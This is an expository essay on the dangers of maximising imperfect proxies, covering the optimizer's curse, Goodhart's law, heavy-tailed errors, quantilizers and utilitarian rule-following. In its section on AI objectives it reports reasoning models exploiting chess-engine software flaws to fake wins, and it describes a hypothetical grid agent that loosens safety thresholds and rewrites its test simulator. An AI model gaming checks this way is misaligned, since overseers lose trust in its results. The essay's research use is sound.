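The same commenter raised a problem with clear thinking as a target. Making people more intelligent without making them more benevolent could be harmful, because someone with bad aims would pursue them more effectively. So in Bob's classroom, the sign of $\beta$ for clear thinking may depend on whether the moral lessons also work.

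## What happens when a proxy is maximised

A measure that is right on average can still mislead people who use it to choose. Suppose ten projects would each produce exactly 100 units of welfare, and our estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20. If we choose the project with the highest estimate, we choose the one with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen project's estimate will average about 131 units, although the project will produce only 100.

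This is the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives its size for a choice between three options. If the three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. With true values one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in a simulation.

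Auctions have a similar winner's curse, since the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

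If all ten projects are equally good, the curse leads only to disappointment, since no other project would have been better. It does harm when we compare the winner with an option whose value we know. An official who could get a certain 120 units for the same money would instead choose the project that looks worth 131, and end up with 100.

### Why vague estimates win

The curse also distorts choices between projects when some estimates are noisier than others. To correct for this, we can combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what we expected of such a project before we saw the estimate. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, and the prior is centred on 0, the corrected estimate is

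$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times \text{the original estimate},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the prior and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With a prior variance of 1, an estimate of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1. An estimate of 5 with noise variance 9 shrinks to 0.5. The project that looked much better is now the worse bet.

Suppose we have ten vague estimates and ten precise ones, for projects that all come from the same prior. The highest vague estimate will average about 4.9 and the highest precise one about 2.2, but the projects behind them will be worth only about 0.5 and 1.1 on average. Someone who uses the uncorrected estimates will usually pick a vague one, and will do about half as much good as someone who corrects them first. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same pattern in selecting people. A fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many people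 from the group with the noisier scores, and an evaluator who allows for noise reverses this.

Estimates of remote effects are usually the vaguest. Project B's late gain has an expected value of 100 units, and B beats A only if at least 60 of them remain after the correction. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* measures how quickly forecasts of long-run trial results become noisier, and extrapolates that trend. On its preferred figures, the corrected value of an effect is 10 per cent of the original estimate after 561 years and 1 per cent after 6,168 years. Both figures fit a noise variance that grows steadily with time. On the same curve, about 24 per cent remains after 200 years, which makes B worth 64. Another version of the analysis puts the 10 per cent mark at 1,600 years, which makes B worth about 87. A wins in both versions, but B's corrected value depends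 a good deal on modelling choices.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that the curse is most worrying when we understand the uncertainty poorly, and that Bayesian corrections are then often unrealistic. The correction needs a figure for the prior variance, and the answer can depend on it. If the prior variance is 9 instead of 1, the estimates of 2 and 5 shrink to 1.8 and 2.5, so the vague estimate is now the higher one. For a job programme, we could use records of earlier programmes to judge which variance is closer to the truth, but we have hardly any such records for effects in 200 years. Leaving the estimates uncorrected also involves an assumption, which is that projects of enormous value are no rarer than modest ones.

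The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows this for randomised experiments, where a decision-maker may want to estimate the winning option's value accurately or to lose as little as possible by choosing the wrong option.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

Correcting for noise doesn't help if the proxy omits something that matters. A government that maximises income could measure it perfectly and still give up too much of its citizens' leisure.

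Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about such omissions. They imagine a person who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work, guided only by a proxy. A list of numbers describes the world, one for each feature that the person cares about, such as leisure, beauty or safety. The model makes these assumptions:

- The true value of the world rises with every feature.
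- The proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of them.
- Each feature has a minimum.
- More of any feature costs more, and there is a limit on the total cost.
- Value, proxy and cost all change smoothly, without jumps.
- The robot eventually settles on a state where the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

Under these assumptions, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Suppose the proxy counts only safety, and the robot stops while leisure is still above its minimum. It could cut leisure slightly and use the freed resources to increase safety. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

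Neth points out that this proof never uses the first assumption. The theorem therefore also covers a proxy that is only correlated with what matters. For example, a council that maximises sales of running shoes as a proxy for health will spend its whole budget on shoes and nothing on clinics.

The theorem's result depends more on the assumption about cost. That assumption implies that cutting a neglected good always frees resources for the measured ones, which is false when the neglected good helps to produce them. A hospital that counts only operations still has a reason to let its surgeons sleep, because they need rest to operate. The theorem also assumes that the maximiser controls everything. A health service that maximises QALYs might neglect kindness on its wards, but it can't stop people from having friends.

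### How much a neglected good costs

The theorem doesn't imply that the outcome is bad. Neth works through a small example in which the world has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Its true value is $x + y$, and we can reach any state with

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0,\ y \ge 0.$$

Each further unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so the best state is balanced, with $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a value of about 6.64. If we can't measure beauty ($y$) and so maximise only $x$, we get $y = 0$ and $x \approx 4.25$, for a value of about 4.25.

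Maximising happiness makes things worse by 1.75 if we start at $(3,3)$, which is worth 6, but slightly better if we start at $(2,2)$, which is worth 4. The table shows the highest happiness we can reach at each level of beauty.

| Beauty | Highest happiness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

From $(3,3)$, we can at first raise happiness without giving up any beauty, because we haven't yet spent everything. The value climbs to 6.58 and then falls. By the end, we are giving up a unit of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the proxy is still rising. Even from $(2,2)$, where the policy ends in a gain, stopping at a value of 6 would have been better.

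In this example, maximising the true value instead of the proxy would gain about 2.4 units, so it is worth giving up as much as that to measure the true value well enough to maximise it.

### When it ends badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a condition called compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, provided that a neglected feature can fall far enough. They also prove the converse. Compactness requires that, for any minimum value we choose, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is closed and bounded. Roughly, no feature can keep rising or falling indefinitely without making the state infeasible or pushing its value below the minimum.

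Suppose beauty in the example can fall to −10, so the world can be hideous, not just plain. Maximising happiness then gives $x \approx 4.32$ and $y = -10$, for a value of about −5.7.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because it only implies that things would go badly if the minimum were low enough. The original example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at $(2,2)$ still ends up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we mapped the values of all states into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, compactness would fail, but maximising happiness would still take us from $(3,3)$ to a worse state.

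He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of some neglected feature. If this holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that we already have more than the minimum of some neglected feature, and that every feasible state with only the minimum of it is worse than the current state. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than we are now. Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever we start. Actual Balance holds at $(3,3)$, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at $(2,2)$.

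Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which are better than the present one, so someone who thinks welfare can be ranked but not measured in units could still use both conditions.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By the theorem, the neglected features end at their minimum, and the condition is that this is worse than what we have. The condition is still useful because people can judge whether they would accept having none of the neglected good, however much they gained of the things they measure. One of Neth's examples is a university department that counts publications and neglects their significance. Few departments would think that any number of trivial papers could make up for losing all significance.

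Neth's results concern the end of the process and don't show how soon the decline begins, so a policy that stops early could do good without doing harm.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the British government's attempts to manage the money supply, observed that patterns in economic data tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

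*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which maximising a proxy can fail to maximise the goal it stands for. The simplest, called regressional, occurs with any inexact measure, because selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as in the optimizer's curse.

In extremal cases, the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. People who sleep eight hours may feel better than people who sleep five, but someone who maximises sleep will spend the day in bed. The data behind the proxy included nobody who slept for twenty hours, so they could not show that the relationship fails there.

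In causal cases, our action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything. In a milder example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Pupils may do better on two different tests, but the score on one becomes a poorer guide to the score on the other.

Adversarial cases involve other people with aims of their own. According to a popular story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed", but such a reward would clearly give people a reason to breed cobras.

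The right response depends on which of these is happening. If we know how noisy the measure is, we can correct for luck with a formula, but that kind of formula would not have helped with the cobra bounty.

### Errors with heavy tails

How far we can safely push a proxy depends partly on how often it is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy $M$ as

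$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. They then ask what happens to $G$ when we keep only the options with the highest $M$.

If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and follow bell curves, stricter selection always helps. The true value is, on average, the same fixed fraction of the score as in the correction for noise. With equal variances, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and one that scores 20 is worth 10. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the highest scores fades towards zero, but very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

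Things are different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the true values of many proposals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We score all of them perfectly except for a random 1 in 1,000, whose scores are too high by at least 10 points and sometimes by thousands.

| Proposals we keep | Share with a mistake | Average true value |
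|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Up to a point, selecting proposals with higher proxy scores raises their average true value. But the top 0.1 per cent consists entirely of proposals that scored highly by mistake, so their average true value is no better than that of a proposal drawn at random. Selecting even more strictly only finds larger mistakes.

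Hard selection is wasted effort here, and it does harm if large errors tend to occur in bad options. Suppose the large errors occur only in proposals whose backers have hidden serious damage, and these proposals are worth −3 on average. The top 0.1 per cent of proposals by proxy score are then also worth −3 on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the expected harm has no limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

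They also estimate roughly how selective we can be. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top options stays clearly positive until we keep fewer than about 1 in 50 billion. But if the errors have a very heavy tail, keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. To keep only the top 1 per cent safely in that case, we would need a correlation of about 0.99995, and few measures of anything people care about come near that.

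The thickness of the tail isn't all that matters, as Majka and El-Mhamdi show with an example in which the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. Maximising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and it does so *faster* when the tail is lighter. Their result is

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a higher $b$ means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of $m = 10$, the expected goal is about 0.01 if $b = 3$ and 0.001 if $b = 4$.

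In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from these results that we can't know in advance where further optimisation turns harmful. They reason that to learn how the errors are distributed, we would have to compare the proxy with the true goal, and if we could do that we wouldn't need the proxy. They also conclude that for general-purpose AI the harmful case is a plausible default. The first conclusion is mostly right, although we can sometimes check a sample of options by more laborious methods. The second is less secure, because the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and not knowing where optimisation turns harmful doesn't imply that we are close to that point.

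### Objectives for AI systems

Much of this research comes from AI, where engineers specify a proxy and then maximise it with a great deal of computing power. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reinforcement learning with a reward model, a simplified model of what people prefer. As training went on, the score on the reward model kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell, as the value does in Neth's example for someone who starts at $(3,3)$.

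Developers commonly try to prevent this with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether this works depends on the tail of the distribution of the reward model's errors. If the tail is light, relaxing the penalty can make the results arbitrarily good. If it is heavy, some ways of behaving earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

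Language models have also found loopholes outside such studies of reward models. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. When the models judged that they couldn't win with legal moves, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify to make an objective safe when it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In one example, a highly capable agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. So the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites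 the simulator that tests the code, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it takes skill even to get a change to the code accepted.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on $I$, the number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right].$$

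Here

- $V$ is the lowest acceptable average performance, on a scale where 1 is the best possible;
- $q$ is the average performance of a capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences, plus half a standard deviation;
- $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest.

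The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out acceptable outcomes. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank many acceptable ones to give the agent alternatives when the first is impossible.

Suppose that $V$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion. The bracket comes to about 4 bits, so a safe objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about preferences, but it isn't obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket to be large enough to produce that requirement, $q$ must be extremely small, since dividing it by 1,000 adds only about 5 bits to the bracket.

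The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned a flood in Leeds is bad would learn nothing about a flood in York. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which the agent can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The limit has the same form, with $p$ as the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that $p$ could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

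This is an improvement, but real preferences connect the groups too. A utilitarian's preferences are an extreme case, since one rule, adding up welfare, ranks every outcome. Stating the rule takes very few bits, but explaining how to recognise welfare in unfamiliar circumstances may take a great many, and the theorem doesn't establish how many.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is a proxy that needs no more than that, and an agent that optimises it to some limited degree does better on average than an agent that knows nothing. This requires only that some of the policies that look best to an ignorant agent may really be better than others. The proof doesn't identify the proxy or the limit, and a designer who picks the wrong proxy, or optimises the right one too far, has no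 guarantee.

### Proxies that err harmlessly

Some proxies differ from the goal, yet maximising them never lowers the goal's value. Stuart Armstrong points out in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that people often confuse two claims. The first is that maximising a proxy achieves no more of the goal than maximising the goal itself would, which is almost a tautology. The second is that maximising the proxy hard enough will eventually lower the goal's value, which doesn't follow from the first.

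His most natural example is a utilitarian who wants the highest total welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If there are 100 people and the worst-off person has 50 units, the total must be at least 5,000. Raising the proxy raises this minimum, so the total can't collapse as the proxy grows without limit, but it can fall along the way. If one person has 4 units and another has a million, moving both to 5 units raises the proxy but cuts the total from 1,000,004 to 10.

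Armstrong also shows how to construct, for any goal that a proxy serves badly, another goal that the same proxy serves better than expected. Let $U$ be the proxy and $V$ the goal that falls behind it, and define a new goal $V' = 2U - V$. If $U$ reaches 10 while $V$ drops to 4, $V'$ is 16. He argues that if we expect our own goals to be like $V$ rather than $V'$, we must be relying on something we know about them, and we should be able to explain what it is.

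Several commenters on the post thought the recipe was cheating, because we don't get to choose our goals to suit our proxies, and nobody wants "twice GDP minus human flourishing". One of them suggested a better way to tell the cases apart. Hard maximisation takes us into unfamiliar conditions, and a correlation in familiar ones is not enough reason to expect the link to hold there. Physics provides a further reason in the case of an object's mass and the number of protons and neutrons in it, and mathematics provides one in the case of the worst-off person's welfare and the average. For GDP and human flourishing, we have little besides the correlation.

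By this test, the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe is a safe proxy as long as the future we would save has a fixed positive value. It is less clear whether life satisfaction is safe, because the evidence that people's answers track their welfare comes from surveys in which nobody gains by giving the highest score.

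## Acting on the objective without maximising one number

Someone can accept Sidgwick's objective without trying to maximise a measurable number. Sidgwick denied that people must always aim at the general happiness. He added that they work better when they concentrate on a narrower goal, and that a happy life seems to need interests besides anyone's happiness. A utilitarian can therefore want people to pursue truth or beauty for its own sake, while using happiness only to decide how far they should pursue each one.

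### Living by common rules

For everyday conduct, Sidgwick mostly relied on ordinary morality. He thought its rules, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, were roughly suited to producing happiness. They partly reflect long experience of which actions please or hurt people. But people mainly noticed effects on those they sympathised with, often misunderstood causes, and deferred to rulers and priests. Ordinary morality is therefore likely to be a poorer guide to effects on strangers or later generations. Sidgwick expected much utilitarian reform to consist of enforcing old rules more strictly, especially against conduct that gives some people obvious pleasure but does greater harm that is remote and hard to see.

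He was cautious about new rules because a better rule may be too complicated for most people to follow, and weakening an old habit is easier than establishing a new one. We should therefore compare keeping the present rule with *trying* to replace it. Suppose a new rule would add 10 units of welfare if people adopted it, but the attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success, and failure would weaken the old rule and lose 8 units. The expected change in welfare from trying is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 8 = -0.8$, so keeping the old rule is better.

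Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles learned from upbringing and experience. At the critical level, we examine a case in detail and accept only a judgement that we could also accept in the position of anyone else involved. Hare argued that critical thinking leads to the same judgements as assessing the act by its effects on everyone's welfare. We need it when principles conflict, as when a father has promised his children a picnic and an old friend from Australia turns up for a single afternoon.

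Nobody can learn endlessly complicated principles, and new situations resemble old ones only in their main features. Hare compared people who decide everything afresh to a driver who has forgotten how to drive and must work out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and brake.

Simple principles also protect us from our own bias. Hare thought that we easily "cook" our calculations, for example by exaggerating the benefits of a convenient lie. Suppose breaking a promise would do good in 2 of the next 100 cases, gaining 10 units each time, but self-interest also leads us to break promises wrongly in 10 other cases, losing 5 units each time. Judging every case would then gain 20 units and lose 50, leaving us 30 units worse off than if we had always kept our promises.

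Hare didn't want to call these principles rules of thumb, because a navigator who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. Hare imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He would be certain the lie was right, but thought he would be a worse man if he didn't feel guilty about it.

Bernard Williams, Smart's opponent in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, explained rules of thumb with the example of a company that handles gas bills. Stopping the process to correct one bill may cost more than the error, but someone who has already noticed the error has no reason to let it stand. A rule that only saves time therefore gives us no reason to follow it once we think we have found an exception. But if we skewed the calculation to get the answer we wanted, we still need the rule. The guilt Hare describes is useful because it can keep us to the rule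 in such cases.

### Secret exceptions

Some exceptions to a rule do good only if they remain rare. Sidgwick's example is celibacy, which would be disastrous if everyone chose it, but which we can openly permit because most people will want to marry anyway. Lying is different because people's reluctance to lie depends partly on thinking it wrong, and would fade if everyone considered such exceptions legitimate.

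An examiner who quietly raises one desperate student's mark may do more good than harm. If examiners announced that they did this, nobody could trust the marks. Sidgwick concluded that it may conceivably be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. He published it, but observed that people tolerate disturbing opinions in a book that they would condemn if they heard them in a public speech.

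He thought such cases were rare. Social disapproval can't restrain acts that nobody knows about, and hiding what one does is bad for one's honesty. The problem would disappear in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, because none of them could expect the others to act on different principles.

Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. An informed few would manage everyone else and keep the reasons from them. He had raised a related objection to Smart's view that we should praise and blame people according to the effects of doing so. He argued that blame works largely because people consider it fair. It would work less well if they knew that others blamed them only for the sake of its effects, so the practice depends on most people not knowing this.

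The same problem can arise within one person. It is hard to blame myself sincerely if I know I am doing it because it is useful. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, connects Sidgwick's secrecy to a split between the impartial theory that justifies our dispositions and the dispositions themselves, which make us the people we are.

A person can know that their fear of heights is useful and still be afraid on a ladder, so it is possible to live with this kind of split. But moral convictions may be more fragile than fears, because they include a belief about what is right. Someone who thinks of honesty only as a useful habit may find it easier to lie.

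Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that accepting the possibility of secret exceptions helps to explain how we can have good reason to accept consequentialism and still disapprove of some of its implications. This is consistent, but if a defender can explain away every feeling of disapproval, it is harder to count such feelings as evidence against the theory. The examiner who acts in secret also has nobody to point out a rigged calculation, so even a convinced utilitarian should distrust the thought that a particular exception is justified but must stay hidden.

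### Is a rule a proxy?

A rule like "keep your promises" is in one sense a proxy for welfare, but people follow it rather than maximise it. If we tried to maximise the number of kept promises, we would make thousands of trivial ones, such as promising to blink. People who follow the rule have fully satisfied it once they keep the promises they have made, so it leaves them free to do other things and doesn't push them towards extremes.

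Sidgwick accepted rules but rejected a single substitute for happiness. The writer Leslie Stephen had proposed judging morality by the "health" of society, by which he seems to have meant its tendency to survive. Sidgwick answered that two equally durable societies may differ greatly in happiness. He also doubted that the sociology of his day could measure health any more precisely than happiness.

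Following a rule can still do harm in unusual cases, and people can comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. Choosing the rules can also reintroduce maximisation. For example, a ministry that tests 1,000 possible rules and adopts the one with the best survey results is exposed to the optimizer's curse.

### Consistent choices

Another remedy is to make consistent choices without writing down an objective. If our preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, we already choose as if maximising the expected value of something. Neth replies that this something could be anything. For example, a university department that cares only about how many papers it publishes can meet every condition. We check for consistency by observing only what people choose, so the check can't show whether their choices do anyone any good.

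Learning all of a person's preferences doesn't avoid the problem either. Under the usual assumptions, it is equivalent to learning the numbers that represent those preferences, which is no easier than writing down the objective.

### Changing the proxy

We could also change the proxy as it begins to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a way of doing this that reaches the best possible state. For each feature of the world, they define its sensitivity as

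$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is the true value, $C$ is the cost and $s_i$ is the amount of feature $i$. Roughly, this is how much good we would do by spending a little more on that feature. At each step, the proxy includes only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot must leave all the others unchanged.

For example, suppose an extra £1 million would add 9 units of welfare if a hospital spent it on shorter waits, 4 on safety and 1 on furniture. The first proxy covers waits and furniture, so the hospital moves money from furniture to waits. As waits get shorter, further spending on them adds less welfare. Once it adds less than spending on safety would, the proxy switches to safety and furniture. The process ends when no transfer can help because an extra pound would add the same welfare wherever it was spent.

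The proof requires the compactness condition and returns that never increase. Someone must also know how much each feature matters and costs at every step. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. The objection is serious, but comparing small changes is easier than valuing whole states. A hospital manager may be sure that another million would do more good if spent on reducing waiting times than on furniture, without being able to say what shorter waits or better furniture are worth in total.

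Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that may change the neglected features. If it can waste them for almost no gain in the proxy, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes resources, a proxy made up of the most sensitive features guarantees some improvement, but only near the starting point. People then have to update the proxy before the robot moves too far from it. The robot must therefore not change the world faster than people can react, and they can't react to effects that will appear in 200 years.

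### Using several proxies

Using several proxies helps if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, 1 proposal in 1,000 had a wildly inflated score, and these proposals made up the entire top 0.1 per cent. Suppose a second, independent panel makes the same kind of mistake equally often, and we rank proposals by the lower of their two scores. Only 1 proposal in a million then has both scores inflated, and the average true value of the top 0.1 per cent rises from 0 to about 3.4.

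This works only if the panels' mistakes are independent. If a proposal's backers can hide serious damage from one panel, they can probably hide it from the other. Neth adds that even a large set of proxies can miss something that nobody can measure. We therefore need some evidence about how the proxies fail before we can take reassurance from their agreement.

### Stopping in time

A less demanding remedy is to maximise a proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. Neth calls this "chill optimization". We only have to notice whether the true value is rising or falling, not measure it. We also have to be able to stop, which a law or a contract may prevent. With AI systems, the method works only if they let us switch them off.

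We may notice a decline in welfare without knowing its cause. If welfare falls after a new policy begins, the policy may be doing harm, or it may be helping while a drought does greater harm, in which case stopping the policy would be a mistake.

Delay is a worse problem. Suppose a policy adds 5 units of welfare in each year it runs, but each of those years causes a loss of 8 units 30 years later. For the first 30 years, only the gains appear, and they add up to 150. The government stops the policy as soon as the first loss appears in year 31, but the 30 years it ran will still cause losses of 240 in total, so the policy's total effect is −90.

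Stopping also makes the annual figures worse. If the policy had continued, its gain of 5 would have partly offset the loss of 8, leaving −3. Without it, the figure is −8 for 30 years. An official who watches only the current figures might conclude that stopping was the mistake and start the policy again.

If a policy's harm takes 200 years to appear, the people who chose the policy won't be alive to stop it. They would have to act on early warning signs instead, which are also proxies and can fail.

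### Good enough

Satisficing means choosing any option that is good enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s, partly because people rarely have the time or knowledge to find the best option. If we accept any project with an expected value of at least 80 units, we may fund either A or B.

Satisficing removes the obligation to go to extremes, but it doesn't forbid them. An agent told to earn at least £1 million would meet that target by robbing a bank of £50 million. An extreme plan may be the surest way to reach a modest target, so an agent that wants to be certain of success could still choose it. Satisficing is also odd as a moral standard, because it may permit us to save five people when we could save those five and five more without sacrificing anything more.

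### Drawing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a method that limits how often an agent takes extreme options. The agent starts with the options people ordinarily choose, ranks them by the proxy, and keeps the top tenth. It then picks one of these at random, with each option's chance proportional to how often people choose it.

Let $g(a)$ be the probability that someone would ordinarily choose option $a$, and let $p(a)$ be its probability under this method. An option outside the top tenth has $p(a) = 0$. Inside it, $p(a) = g(a)/0.1$, because we divide by the total probability of the options we kept. So no option becomes more than ten times as likely as usual. If $h(a)$ is the harm that an option does, and is never negative, then

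$$\sum_a p(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; 10\sum_a g(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary choice. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary options would secretly do 500 units of harm, so ordinary choice has an expected harm of 0.5. Even if all the harmful options are in the top tenth, the chance of drawing one from that tenth is 1 in 100, and the expected harm is 5. If a harmful option has the highest score, a maximiser will choose it and do 500 units of harm.

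The guarantee holds even if nobody observes the harm, so it covers remote effects too. No other method with the same cap on each option's probability could achieve a higher average score. To get the highest average, we would raise the best-scoring option to ten times its usual probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which gives us the top tenth again.

But a limit of ten times the harm of ordinary choice is reassuring only if ordinary choice does little harm. Someone who is clueless about the long-run effects of everyday conduct learns only that the expected harm is at most ten times an unknown number. The method also limits how often someone takes a rare opportunity to do good. If 1 donor in 1,000 would ordinarily fund an asteroid survey, a donor who uses the method funds it at most 1 time in 100, however valuable it is. The guarantee also applies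 to each choice separately, so the harm can add up over many choices.

### Being unsure what to maximise

In the 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that maximising something is dangerous unless we are confident that we have identified the right thing and left nothing important out. Effective altruists disagree about what is good and are often unsure of their own views, so he wanted them to temper the aim of doing the most good with moderation and a concern for other values.

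One reply is that he has described the danger of maximising the *wrong* thing. If an extreme plan would probably destroy something valuable that we have overlooked, its expected value is low, so someone who calculates that value correctly will avoid the plan. Armstrong argues this in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, using the example of an agent that is unsure what people care about.

The agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables, and investing $x$ in a variable raises it from 0 to $\sqrt{x}$. People care about 105 of the variables. The agent knows five of them, but doesn't know which 100 of the other 1,000 people care about. The results below assume that the same investment raises every variable by the same amount.

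| What the agent maximises | Each of the 5 known variables | Each of the other 1,000 | Mean of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected lowest of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the mean of the five known variables neglects everything else, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts. Including the uncertain variables nearly doubles the mean of the variables that matter. If the agent assumes that losing any one variable would be terrible, and so maximises the lowest one, it spreads its investment evenly.

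Armstrong also made some of the uncertain variables much harder to raise. When only a few are harder to raise, the agent mostly neglects them, on the chance that they don't matter. Once about 40 are harder to raise, the chance that none of them matters is below 2 per cent, and the agent raises every variable to the same level.

Much of this caution comes from diminishing returns. If each unit of investment always raised a variable by the same amount, an agent maximising the expected mean would put everything into the known variables, because a unit there certainly counts and a unit elsewhere has only a 1-in-10 chance of counting. That would be correct if people cared about the mean, but it would do great damage if the agent should have protected the lowest variable. The agent should therefore also account for uncertainty about how the variables combine.

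The agent also starts with a complete list of variables and knows that people want more of each one that matters. Armstrong acknowledges that making such a list would be hard. People may care about a variable, such as population size when we assess bed nets, without our knowing whether they want it high or low. Commenters raised the problems of changing values and of people who exploit the agent's efforts, neither of which the example addresses.

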